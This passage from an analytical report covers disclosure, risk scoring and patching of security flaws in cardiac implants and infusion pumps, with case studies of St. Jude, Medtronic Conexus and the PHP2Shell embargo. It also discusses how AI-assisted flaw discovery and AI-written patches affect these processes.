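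MedSec's defenders argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have used an embargo to delay. A fall in the share price put pressure on its managers that a private letter would not have. Security research also costs money, which a firm that funds its own work has to recover somehow. Muddy Waters said it had left out the details an attacker would need.

Critics replied that patients had learned of a danger when no remedy was available. A more frightening report would also bring a larger profit, and the arrangement depended on keeping the maker uninformed until the bet was in place. Muddy Waters' report included a cardiologist's advice that patients disconnect their home monitors. Following this advice could have harmed patients, because clinics would have learned of rhythm disturbances much later. The FDA advised patients to keep the monitors connected.

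Part of the evidence was also weak. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as signs of a crashed implant. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Kevin Fu, who had worked on the 2008 ICD experiment, pointed out that a working implant shows the same messages when it is not connected to a heart.

St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation in federal court in Minnesota. To win, it would have had to show that the central statements were false. In October 2016, a security firm hired by Muddy Waters for its defence reported that it had reproduced attacks on the implants. On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that the implants and their home monitor had security flaws. The agency did not endorse everything in the report, but its confirmation made St. Jude's broad denial very hard to maintain.

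By then the device maker Abbott had bought St. Jude, and Abbott released a first software update that same month. A firmware update for the pacemakers followed in August 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that about 465,000 devices needed it. The newspaper also cited a January government advisory, according to which only a highly skilled attacker could exploit one of the flaws. That is less reassuring now that attackers can get some of the skill from an AI model.

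The strongest objection to MedSec's method is that a researcher who profits from a falling share price gains nothing if the flaw is fixed quietly. This objection holds whether or not MedSec's findings were correct. AI makes the method easier to copy, because an investor could search many device makers' products at once and choose the most alarming result.

### Medtronic: a dispute of a year and a half

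Rios followed the usual process again in January 2017, this time with another researcher, Jonathan Butts. They told Medtronic that the programmers for its heart implants did not adequately check the software updates they received over the internet. An attacker might have been able to use this flaw to change a programmer's software and, through it, a patient's treatment.

Medtronic agreed that there were flaws but considered the risk low. The government published an advisory in February 2018, and the company offered precautions but no patch. Rios and Butts thought this was inadequate. In August 2018, about a year and a half after their first report, they presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference.

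Two months later, Medtronic stopped about 34,000 programmers from downloading updates over the internet and had its staff install updates in person instead. The FDA announced the change on 11 October 2018. The change required no surgery and no alteration to any implant, so it is hard to see why Medtronic had to wait 21 months to make it. Medtronic probably judged the danger by what it thought attackers were likely to do, rather than by what the researchers had already done, as the researchers did.

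MedSec's approach got a faster response. St. Jude's first update came less than five months after the short seller's report, compared with 21 months for Medtronic. But two cases are weak evidence, and St. Jude was in the middle of a $25 billion takeover, which made bad news unusually expensive. Medtronic faced no firm publication date, so a fairer conclusion from its case is that private reporting works poorly without one.

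### More reports than people can check

AI first affects this procedure by increasing the number of reports a maker has to check. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the security team for the PHP programming language published 15 confirmed flaws and closed 106 reports that were invalid, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. It still had a backlog. Daubois blames the increase in reports on AI tools that make them much easier to write, and says that ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one.

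Reports about medical devices would be harder to check than reports about PHP, which anyone can run on an ordinary computer. Checking a report about an infusion pump may require the right model with the right firmware, and an engineer who knows how the pump should behave. Forescout's researchers spent most of their time weeding out their AI system's unconfirmed findings. A less careful finder could send the device maker every finding and leave it to do that work.

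AI also helps the teams that receive reports. The PHP team uses an OpenAI model to test whether the claimed harm is real and to group reports with a common cause, although a person makes every decision. Duplicate reports deserve attention because they indicate that a flaw is easy to find, which is a good reason to shorten the embargo.

A confirmed flaw then needs an entry in the public databases. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds a severity score and the names of affected products. Hospitals use software that compares these names with their equipment lists. If an entry lacks product names, the software may not find a match, and the hospital may not learn that it owns an affected device.

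Both databases had problems before the latest AI models appeared. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced its analysis of new entries, and a large backlog built up. In April 2025 the US government's contract for running the CVE list was within a day of expiring when CISA extended it. By the first half of 2026, people were publishing more than 200 flaws a day.

Some organisations avoid part of the queue by assigning numbers to flaws in their own products. PHP does this, as do several device makers, including Medtronic and Philips. Daubois notes that projects relying on the software-sharing site GitHub for their numbers can wait weeks for a review. The drawback is that a maker that assigns its own numbers also makes the first decision on whether a report counts as a flaw, the question Medtronic and the two researchers had argued about.

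### The AI companies' own rules

Companies whose models find flaws have had to decide how long to keep them secret. Anthropic gives makers 90 days for flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, and may wait up to 45 more before publishing the full details. OpenAI's June 2025 policy deliberately sets no fixed deadline. Google's Project Zero has a 90-day deadline, and in July 2025 it began a trial in which it also names the maker and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without saying what the flaw is.

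Naming the product would let hospitals at least watch it more closely. Google did not name the product in which its Gemini model found a critical flaw in October 2026, describing it only as hospital software. If the software is widely used, the name alone could tell attackers where to search with their own AI models, so the week-one notice is riskier than it was when searching took months.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview under agreements with confidentiality terms that some of them had requested. In May, after a member of Congress objected, Anthropic allowed the organisations to share their findings with outsiders, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Most participants were large technology and security companies, and health systems were still hoping to join, so hospitals depended on what the participants chose to pass on.

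These rules are voluntary and differ from one company to the next. A 90-day limit suits software that a maker can update online, and might suit a home monitor. It is very short for pacemaker firmware, because St. Jude's update arrived a year after the flaws became public. An AI company that reports a flaw in an implant will probably have to agree to a longer period, and someone outside the maker needs to check that the maker is using the time to fix the flaw.

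### PHP2Shell: an embargo that almost held

The best recent test of an embargo comes from outside medicine. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an outsider run software on a website's server. A PHP developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, but nobody could show how to exploit it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the security team considered several repairs but feared the side effects of each and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months.

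On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack. It had been auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that gives free-software projects access to restricted security models. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and Google's security business Wiz reported it on 24 August. The searches were not completely separate, since Calif was part of OpenAI's programme, but three reports within two weeks leave little doubt that others could have found the fault too.

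The patch needed careful coordination because PHP's developers publish only source code, which other organisations turn into the versions that people install. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the team worked with these distributors and with firewall companies, which prepared rules to protect sites that would not update immediately. Close to 100 vendors eventually knew about the flaws. They wanted the patches ready at the moment of disclosure because AI models can quickly turn news of a flaw into an exploit, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026).

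The PHP bugs stayed secret for about ten weeks, until just before the planned release on 22 October. Rumours then spread on social media, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the video kept circulating after Calif deleted it and helped others work on exploits. The PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not release the patch sooner because distributors were still packaging it.

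One distributor, Chainguard, then published its patched versions more than six hours before everyone else. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out the defence given by Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On 16 October, one of the original researchers had told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself with its own tools and an AI model given a basic prompt. Lorenc concluded that attackers could do the same, and said that other security companies had confirmed attacks.

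Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that those companies had seen only probing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, while the Foundation says it knew of no working exploit at the time of release. Both can be true if the early attempts failed. Some alarming evidence was also false, because several exploits that people showed off online worked only against specially altered copies of PHP.

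Barnes thinks Chainguard's decision was wrong, and the criticism is convincing for those last six hours. The decision gave Chainguard's customers a little more time, but it also let attackers study a finished patch before most other users could install it. Lorenc's account is more worrying for longer embargoes, because Chainguard needed one evening and a vague hint, and any embargo with a hundred participants will produce hints.

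Even so, the embargo mostly worked. Owners took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and the feared wave of break-ins was largely averted, as Whittaker (2026) reported nine days later in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. But the repair was incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, describes a November release that corrected part of it.

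A flaw in a component that many pump and monitor makers share would need a similar embargo, involving a large group of companies that must each test the patch on their own devices. The embargo would probably last longer than ten weeks, and hospitals could not switch off their pumps for a day as website owners did with their sites. A flaw in one maker's pacemaker involves far fewer people and is harder for outsiders to find, so it is more likely to stay secret. Makers of shared components could reduce the risk by preparing protective advice at the start of an embargo, so that hospitals can use it if the flaw becomes known early.

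PHP's developers had known about the problem for two years and had put off fixing it partly because nobody could demonstrate an attack. Medtronic judged the risk similarly in early 2018 and left its implant programmers unchanged. Device makers that set aside reports because an attack seemed impractical now have reason to reopen them, since an AI model may be able to develop a working attack.

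## Judging the danger and preparing a fix

Once a maker has confirmed a flaw in a pacemaker or a pump, it has to decide how urgently to fix it. Makers usually give the flaw a technical score and then judge whether it could harm a patient. Attackers' skill often affects the judgment about harm but has little effect on the score. The maker then has to write a patch, which AI is already good at, and show that the patch is safe.

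### Scoring a flaw with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or more are critical. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. Its designers built CVSS for office computers and servers, and version 3.0, the one in the FDA's guidance on devices already in use, has no measure for injury to a patient. Version 4.0, published in November 2023, lets scorers note a danger to people.

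Coley and Chase (2019) turned each term of CVSS version 3.0 into questions about medical devices in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and wrote the rubric under contract to the FDA. The FDA later qualified it as a development tool and explained the decision in *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision*. Device makers can therefore use the rubric with the FDA without defending the method each time.

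| Term | What scorers decide | How the medical rubric applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How near the attacker has to be: network, adjacent, local or physical contact | A radio link with a range of about ten feet or less is local, and a longer one is adjacent. A device on an ordinary computer network gets the "network" rating even behind a hospital firewall |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack works at will or needs special circumstances | Scorers assume that the attacker already knows everything about the device |
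| Privileges required | Which access rights the attacker needs first | Devices without separate user accounts, as many old ones are, get the worst rating |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to do something first | It counts if a nurse has to approve a changed drug table on the pump |
| Scope | Whether the attack can reach beyond the component with the flaw | It can if a faulty programmer could put harmful firmware on an implant |
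| Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read | Treatment details and physiological readings are high |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can change | Changing a dose or an infusion rate is high |
| Availability | How much the attacker can block | Preventing or significantly delaying treatment is high |

Scorers who don't know an answer must choose the most severe one. Coley and Chase recommend scoring in a group that includes people who know the device's engineering and its clinical use, because the right answer can depend on the ward. A flaw that keeps a doctor from seeing a device's recent history for five seconds may not matter, but a one-minute delay in an emergency room may be fatal.

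Scope proved hard to apply in a February 2019 pilot. Coley and Chase give the example of a home monitor that only reads data from a pacemaker. If an attacker can alter the readings on their way to the hospital, the scope is unchanged because the pacemaker is unaffected. But a maker might save on maintenance by giving the monitor the same software library as the device used to program the pacemaker. A flaw in that monitor could then let an attacker reprogram the pacemaker, which would change the scope.

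These eight terms produce the base score. Scorers can then lower it based on three things that change over time: how good the known exploits are, whether a fix exists and how certain the report is. A hospital can also adjust the score to fit its own circumstances, such as keeping the device in a locked room.

CVSS 3.0 scores don't reflect how many patients a flaw could affect. A flaw in a pacemaker affects one patient per implant, as Coley and Chase point out, while a flaw in a programmer could affect everyone whose implant it adjusts. A compromised cloud service can affect even more people. A ransomware attack on the radiotherapy company Elekta disrupted cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*).

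Scorers also rate each flaw separately. An attacker might use one moderate flaw to get into a pump's computer and another to take control of it, and neither score would reflect the combined danger. This will matter more if AI systems become good at finding such combinations.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) describes how a maker should judge the danger a security flaw poses to patients. The maker estimates how easily someone could exploit the flaw, for which the FDA suggests CVSS or a similar system. It also estimates how badly a patient could be harmed, on a five-level scale from temporary discomfort to death. It can then plot the flaw on a chart of exploitability against severity. Some flaws will fall in the middle, where the answer is unclear, but the FDA still wants the maker to classify the risk as either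 *controlled*, meaning the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptable, or *uncontrolled*, meaning it is not.

A maker may count protections outside the device when judging whether a risk is controlled. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker has no patch yet and tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which controls the risk for the time being. Loss of private data does not count as patient harm, so the FDA considers the risk controlled if a misconfigured database in a laboratory analyser lets an outsider read patients' records but not change them.

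Makers can usually fix a controlled risk through a routine update, without reporting it to the FDA at the time. For an uncontrolled risk, federal rules require a report on the correction, normally within ten working days of starting it. The 30-day and 60-day periods in the guidance are conditions for skipping that report. The FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting requirement if all of the following are true:

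- The maker knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, recommends interim protection and makes a plan for a fix.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, tests the change and distributes it.
- It belongs to an organisation for sharing security warnings, such as Health-ISAC, and gives it the notices sent to customers.

A maker that takes 90 days therefore has to report the correction, but being late does not by itself break the law. In some circumstances, a maker can meet the 60-day condition with a lasting protective measure instead of a patch. However, the FDA may treat a device as violating the law if the maker leaves an uncontrolled risk uncorrected.

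Section 524B sets its own timing rules but doesn't specify a number of days. Makers of the connected devices it covers must issue patches for known unacceptable flaws "on a reasonably justified regular cycle". For critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks, they must do so "as soon as possible out of cycle". A maker might update a patient monitor every three months and a pacemaker once a year, but it would have to persuade the FDA that these intervals were reasonable.

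A patch that corrects a danger to health can also be a recall, even if every device stays where it is. The FDA assigns recalls to three classes:

- Class I: a reasonable probability of serious injury or death.
- Class II: possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: harm is unlikely.

The FDA's 2016 guidance describes devices with unfixed, uncontrolled risks in the wording used for Class I recalls, so a firmware update could get the same label as the removal of a defective implant. This gives manufacturers, who usually make the first assessment, an incentive to call a doubtful risk controlled.

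### Conexus: a score of 9.3 and advice to carry on

On 21 March 2019, the FDA warned of two flaws in Conexus, the radio system in many Medtronic ICDs and CRT-Ds. The flaws affected hundreds of thousands of units, according to *FDA, DHS Alert to Cybersecurity Flaws Affecting Medtronic Cardiac Devices, Programmers, Monitors* (Mulero, 2019).

The system did not encrypt its data or check who was sending commands. Someone nearby could therefore read an implant's memory, or change it to affect how the device worked, according to CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)*. The affected models included the Maximo II, a later version of the ICD in the 2008 experiment.

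CISA scored the missing encryption at 6.5 and the missing check on commands at 9.3. It based the higher score on an attack from an adjacent position that needed no special circumstances, access rights or help from anyone else. CISA also judged that the attack could reach beyond the flawed component and that its effects on integrity and availability were high.

CVSS converts these ratings into two scores for Conexus, 2.8 out of a possible 3.9 for exploitability and 5.8 out of about 6 for impact. Because the scope changed, scorers multiply the sum by 1.08 and round up, which gives 9.3.

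Small disagreements about how to rate a flaw can change its score considerably. CISA's score would have been 8.1 if it had left the scope unchanged, or 8.0 if it had instead treated the need to catch the radio while it was on as a special circumstance. Vulners, a website that collects records of flaws, lists a score of 6.5 under the same advisory, with unchanged scope, a high effect on integrity and none on availability. Those ratings fit the missing check on commands, so another scorer seems to have rated the same flaw almost three points lower than CISA did.

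The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019) told patients to keep using the implants and to leave their home monitors plugged in, and told doctors not to replace an implant solely because of the flaws. Doctors could not switch off the radio, and the FDA did not ask them to update or reprogram the devices at that stage.

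The FDA gave this advice because it judged that the benefits of remote monitoring outweighed the practical risk of an attack, and it knew of no patient harmed by the flaws. An attacker had to be close to the patient while the implant's radio was on. Outside the clinic, the radio came on only briefly, at times that varied between patients. Inside the clinic, staff had to start each session with equipment that works only at very close range.

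Both judgments can be right because CISA and the FDA answered different questions. CISA rated what a well-informed attacker could do to an implant. The FDA compared the chance of such an attack with the dangers of the steps that would prevent it. Unplugging the monitor would have delayed news of rhythm disturbances, and replacing the implant would have meant surgery. Suppose, for illustration, that early replacement seriously harmed one patient in a hundred. Replacement would then make sense only if each patient's chance of an equally harmful attack, over the remaining life of the implant, were higher than that.

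Medtronic still had to address the flaws despite the FDA's advice to patients. The agency did not label the risk controlled or uncontrolled in its notice, but Medtronic was already preparing updates when the notice came out.

### If attackers become more skilled

If an AI system let someone with little training do what the Conexus researchers did, the base score would still be 9.3, because Coley and Chase tell scorers to ignore how hard a flaw was to discover. In effect, scorers have always had to assume the kind of attacker that AI may now make common, one who knows the program code, the built-in passwords and the service manuals, and can obtain any software that puts this knowledge to use.

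The optional adjustment for known exploits lowers the Conexus score from 9.3 to 8.5 if nobody has an exploit. The score returns to 9.3 once a reliable exploit is widely available. But CISA published only base scores for Conexus, so a hospital that ranked its flaws by those scores would not see this change.

The maker's judgment of exploitability depends much more on the skill an attack requires. A maker that called a risk controlled because only a rare specialist could carry out the attack now has to repeat the assessment.

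Changing a risk assessment also creates a problem with the FDA's deadlines, because both are counted from when the maker learns of the flaw. If a maker learned of a flaw in 2022 and decides in 2026 that the risk has become uncontrolled, both deadlines passed years ago. The FDA asks makers to reassess risks regularly, but its guidance gives no new starting date for such a case.

Much of the Conexus judgment would stay the same. An unnecessary shock would be just as dangerous, the attacker would still have to get close to the implant and wait for its radio to turn on, and surgery would be no safer. In the illustration above, AI could raise a patient's chance of attack from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and replacing the implant would still be a hundred times more dangerous than keeping it. The advice to patients would probably not change, although Medtronic would have more reason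 to hurry.

The answer could be different for an infusion pump on a hospital network. An attacker doesn't have to stand near the pump, so lack of skill may have been one of the main barriers. Keeping firmware unpublished also protects less than it did, but a locked door or a button that a nurse has to press still protects as well as before.

In a 2026 MITRE paper drawing on interviews with device makers, hospitals and security companies, Chase and colleagues examine how risk analysis should adapt to new technology. They discuss AI in medical devices and in the development of device software, not attackers who use AI to find flaws. The closest parallel they discuss is quantum computers, which could eventually break much of the encryption that devices now use. As with AI-assisted attacks, the attacker becomes more capable while the device stays the same.

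Such an attacker could forge software updates, and a simple patch would not solve the problem because the weakness is in the design. If doctors needed physical access to reprogram an implant, changing its encryption would take a medical procedure. Chase and colleagues think doctors are unlikely to perform one for that reason alone.

They conclude that makers can extend their existing practices rather than adopt an entirely new approach. This also seems right for AI-assisted attacks, since the FDA's method already considers exploitability. The timing is harder, however, because a new AI model can make an estimate of attackers' skill outdated within months, whereas makers have had years of warning about quantum computers.

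### From a component's patch to a device's patch

Before a medical device maker can prepare a patch, the supplier of a shared component often has to correct the flaw first. The Axeda remote-support program had flaws in every version, according to the FDA, and its supplier, PTC, told device makers to upgrade to version 6.9.1 or later. A maker that had built an older version into its device therefore also had to accept any other changes PTC had made since.

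The device maker also has to find out which of its products contain the component. For this it needs an accurate software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software in each device. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA now wants makers to treat security as part of the whole quality system, including purchasing. Purchasing contracts could require suppliers to deliver fixes promptly.

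Engineers then fit the corrected component into each product. This can be difficult in a small device, because limited memory, power and computing capacity restrict the protections it can run. An implant also has to run for years on one battery, so even a modest increase in radio use or computing could mean the patient needs their next operation sooner.

Next, the maker has to show that the patch removes the flaw without creating new dangers. Under the FDA's guidance, a fix should not put the device's safety or essential functions at more risk than the original flaw did. For an ICD, engineers would need to check that it still recognises dangerous rhythms, delivers shocks correctly and keeps pacing during the update. They would have to repeat many of these tests for every affected model. Some tests, such as measuring a slight increase in battery use, can't be rushed.

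Some flaws are beyond the reach of any patch, as with the Fresenius Kabi pumps that needed new hardware.

### When the FDA has to approve a patch

Whether a maker needs the FDA's permission to release a patch depends on the device and on what the patch changes. Most infusion pumps and patient monitors reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or substantially alters the device's intended use. A routine patch that only closes a security flaw normally does neither, so the maker can release it after its own tests.

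Pacemakers and ICDs are Class III devices, the most strictly regulated group. (Recall classes are a separate system, in which Class I is the most serious.) The FDA approves each product based on detailed evidence about its design. Before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, the maker must get approval for a supplement to the original application.

An implant's firmware controls treatment as well as communication, so a security patch can easily affect safety. If Medtronic made an ICD reject commands from unknown equipment, a mistake in the new check could lock out a doctor's own programming device in an emergency. Some patches for Class III devices are routine. In one of the FDA's examples, malicious software on a computer attached to a Class III device collects browsing data without affecting treatment. The maker can update that computer without prior approval and mention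 the change in its annual report.

The FDA's standard review period for a significant change to a Class III device is 180 days, three times the 60-day period for fixes in its security guidance, although minor software changes can go through a faster procedure. In one example from the guidance, a pacemaker or defibrillator has a built-in password that would let an outsider reprogram it, and the maker distributes a tested emergency patch within 60 days.

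Fixing Conexus took much longer. In 2019, the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, told doctors that Medtronic would inform them when regulators had approved the updates. When CISA published the third revision of its advisory, more than 14 months after the original announcement, patches existed for newer implants such as the Evera and Viva, but eight product lines on the affected list, including the Maximo II, still had none. Patches for three CRT-D lines were available only in the United States, possibly because regulators elsewhere had not yet approved them.

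Despite the delay, Medtronic may still have met the FDA's 60-day condition. The company had added ways to monitor and respond to improper use of the radio system, and the FDA can accept such measures if they reduce the risk enough. Implants without a patch still had the original weakness.

### What AI-written patches can speed up

In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered AI systems that searched widely used free software for flaws planted by the organisers and wrote patches without human help. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied 11 patches for those. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

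The health research agency ARPA-H helped fund the contest because hospitals depend on the same kinds of software. It also runs UPGRADE, a programme to automate how hospital equipment is patched. In the contest, a patch had to stop the attack without breaking the software's existing functions. That standard suits a program that reads files, but an infusion pump also has to keep delivering the right dose while its battery runs low or a nurse changes the rate.

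AI companies have since applied the same approach to software in everyday use. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 human-reviewed security fixes to open-source projects in six months. A year later, Google announced that Gemini 4 Argon could find and patch critical flaws. The following month, Anthropic helped prepare the patch for the EDK II server firmware. As of early December 2026, no manufacturer appears to have announced an AI-written patch for implant or infusion pump firmware.

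A patch can also look correct but be incomplete, as PHP's October 2026 patch was. Chase and colleagues warn that AI-written code might contain unusual mistakes that are hard to detect, since many checking tools look for well-known patterns. They did not ask device makers how much AI-written code they use, so their interviews don't show how common the problem might be.

Besides helping with the patch, AI could probably look for the same mistake in a maker's other products, write test cases and draft documents for the FDA. It can't do much to shorten weeks-long tests on physical devices, the FDA's review or the wait for a patient's next appointment. If writing the code had taken a tenth of the 14 months after the Conexus announcement, an instant patch would have saved only about six weeks.

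Bundling fixes may save more time. A maker tests a firmware release as a whole, so if AI wrote forty patches in a week, the maker could put them all through one round of safety tests. It would still have to release an urgent fix separately, and if the bundle failed a test, engineers would have to work out which change caused the failure.

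## Updating a device inside a patient

Installing even a tested patch on a pacemaker or an ICD briefly interferes with a device that may be keeping the patient alive. The best record of such updates comes from St. Jude Medical's implants. The company's new owner, Abbott, patched the home monitors, the pacemakers and the ICDs in turn, and later published the results of more than 400,000 implant updates.

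### Thirty-seven months to reach a quarter of the implants

| Date | Months since the public report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2016 | 0 | The short seller Muddy Waters publishes its claims |
| 9 January 2017 | 4.5 | Patch for the home monitor |
| 29 August 2017 | 12 | New firmware for pacemakers |
| 17 April 2018 | 20 | New firmware for ICDs and CRT-Ds |
| September 2019 | 37 | About 25% of active implants have the new firmware |

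The FDA had confirmed that someone with an altered home monitor could send commands to an implant, drain its battery or make it pace or shock wrongly. The first patch therefore went to the monitor, Merlin@home. Qian, Channels and colleagues report in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* that the patch reached nearly all the units in active use. But it did not fix every known problem in the implants themselves, according to a federal advisory reported by Fortune (2017).

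The new pacemaker firmware limited the commands the device would accept by radio and stopped it from sending unencrypted data. Mezher (2017) reports in *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* that pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 already had the new firmware. The release counted as a recall, but Abbott (2017) called it a planned update.

The ICD firmware covered 11 product families. Mulero (2018), in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, reports that it also makes the ICD vibrate to warn the patient if the battery is draining abnormally fast, a feature unrelated to attacks. Some of these ICDs had been recalled in 2016 for that fault.

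The FDA's advice became firmer between the two releases. In 2017 it asked doctors to discuss the risks and benefits at the next regular visit and decide for each patient (American Hospital Association, 2017). In 2018 it recommended the ICD update for all eligible patients (American Hospital Association, 2018). The battery alert probably explains part of the change, because it dealt with a fault that could stop an ICD from working. By then, the FDA also had several months of experience with the pacemaker update.

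Even so, three quarters of the implants still had the old firmware in September 2019, two years after the pacemaker release and 17 months after the ICD release. Most heart patients visit a clinic about once a year, so the need to travel cannot fully explain the delay. Many patients must have left appointments without the update even though the clinic's programmer could have installed it.

### Why the monitor was easier to patch

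The monitors downloaded their patch automatically. If the download failed, Abbott could try again or send a new monitor, and the clinic would miss some data in the meantime. A cardiologist had advised unplugging the monitors in Muddy Waters' report, and those that patients had unplugged could not receive the patch until someone plugged them back in.

An implant has to stop running its normal program while new firmware loads, and if something goes wrong, replacing the device requires surgery. St. Jude could in principle have designed the home monitor to install implant firmware overnight, but that would have given every monitor the ability to change a patient's treatment, which was the danger the researchers had complained about.

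### What happens during the visit

The update takes about three minutes. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) sets out the steps for clinics. When staff connect the programmer to the implant, it displays a notice that an update is available. If the patient's heart is beating very fast, the programmer does not offer the update, because the patient may soon need a shock. Otherwise, a doctor or technician confirms the update and holds a wand, a short-range antenna, over the implant until the new firmware has loaded. If the connection breaks, they reposition the wand and restart the download. Afterwards, they read the implant again to check that it works.

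During the update, the implant runs in a simple backup mode. It paces only the lower part of the heart, at 67 beats a minute, and an ICD cannot deliver shocks. The patient's settings return when the update ends. For *pacemaker-dependent* patients, whose hearts beat too slowly or not at all without pacing, Mezher reports that Abbott wanted clinics to do the update only where staff had temporary pacing equipment and a spare pacemaker at hand.

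By November 2019 doctors had updated about 406,000 implants. Abbott published the rates of harm, which give the following approximate numbers of patients.

| Outcome | Rate | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort from backup pacing | 0.020% | 81 |
| Minor harm, such as dizziness or breathlessness | 0.007% | 28 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | 0.0002% | 1 |
| Additional surgery | 0.004% | 16 |
| Any complication | 0.032% | 130 |

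Complications were more common with pacemakers (0.050%) than with ICDs (0.011%), probably because more pacemaker patients depend on steady pacing and feel when it changes. The results were close to what doctors had been told to expect. *Cybersecurity for Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Baranchuk, Refaat and colleagues) reports Abbott's advance estimates for the pacemakers, which were a 0.003% chance of losing all function, a 0.023% chance of losing the settings and a 0.161% chance of a failed update.

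A company that wants doctors to install its update has a reason to present the results favourably, and clinics may not have reported every case of dizziness. The number of replacement operations is more reliable because they are hard to overlook. Qian and colleagues report that in 2020 Leslie Saxon and colleagues counted nine replacements among 220,500 updated pacemakers and eight among 196,800 updated ICDs, or about one in 24,500 for each type.

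The two accounts disagree about why patients needed surgery. Saxon's team attributed all 17 replacements to implants that got stuck in backup mode. Abbott blamed an existing hardware fault for the ICD operations, but attributed the pacemaker operations to the doctor's discretion or special circumstances. The company was preparing programmer software that would detect the hardware fault before the update started, and expected this to halve the overall surgery rate to 0.002%.

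### At what risk of attack does updating pay?

Cardiologists disagreed about the update. In 2018 Baranchuk and colleagues, writing for a council of the American College of Cardiology, said that most people considered the theoretical danger of an attack far greater than the risk of the update. Two years later, Saxon's team concluded that "deferring an update is a justifiable decision", because nobody had reported an attack. Neither group estimated how likely an attack would have to be for the update to be worth its risk, but Abbott's results allow a rough calculation.

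Updating pays if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the harm it is expected to cause. The break-even point is therefore:

*break-even chance of attack = chance of serious harm from the update × severity of that harm ÷ severity of the attack*

"Attack" means a harmful attack that the new firmware would have prevented during the implant's remaining life. The unit of severity is one extra operation to replace the implant. The sum leaves out discomfort that lasts only as long as the update, and assumes the patient is already at the clinic for another reason.

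For a patient who does not depend on their pacemaker, the chance of needing surgery after an update is about one in 25,000. The most likely serious attack would also lead to one operation, by draining the battery and forcing an early replacement. Updating therefore makes surgery less likely if the chance of such an attack is above one in 25,000.

Both an attack and a failed update are more dangerous for a patient who depends on pacing. Baranchuk and colleagues warn that such a patient could faint or die suddenly if someone blocked the pacing or drained the battery. Suppose an attack is as bad as 20 operations, and a failed update is only as bad as two because staff have temporary pacing ready. Nobody has published a separate complication rate for dependent patients, but the nine replaced pacemakers give an upper limit. If all nine belonged to dependent patients, the rate for this group was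 0.02% if one in five updated patients was dependent, or 0.08% if only one in twenty was.

| Pacemaker patient | Chance of serious harm from update | Severity of that harm | Severity of attack | Updating pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not dependent | 0.004% | 1 | 1 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Dependent, 1 in 5 of those updated | 0.02% | 2 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Dependent, 1 in 20 of those updated | 0.08% | 2 | 20 | 1 in 12,500 |

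The severities are guesses, and a patient might reasonably choose others. With these guesses, dependent patients had at least as much reason as anyone else to accept the update, unless they were very rare among those updated. The result does not support the common intuition that they should wait. If an update goes wrong, a doctor and pacing equipment are in the room, whereas an attack could happen anywhere.

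The chance of an attack is harder to estimate. Roughly a million Abbott implants ran the old firmware for the three years after the Muddy Waters report, or about three million implant-years, with no known harmful attack. If something has not happened in *n* chances, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Here the upper limit is one in a million per year, or one in 200,000 over five remaining years, which is too low to justify updating in any of the three cases. However, this assumes that doctors would recognise every attack. If they recognised only one in eight, the five-year limit would rise to one in 25,000. Deferring the pacemaker update was therefore defensible in 2019, though not obviously right.

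### How AI-assisted discovery enters the sum

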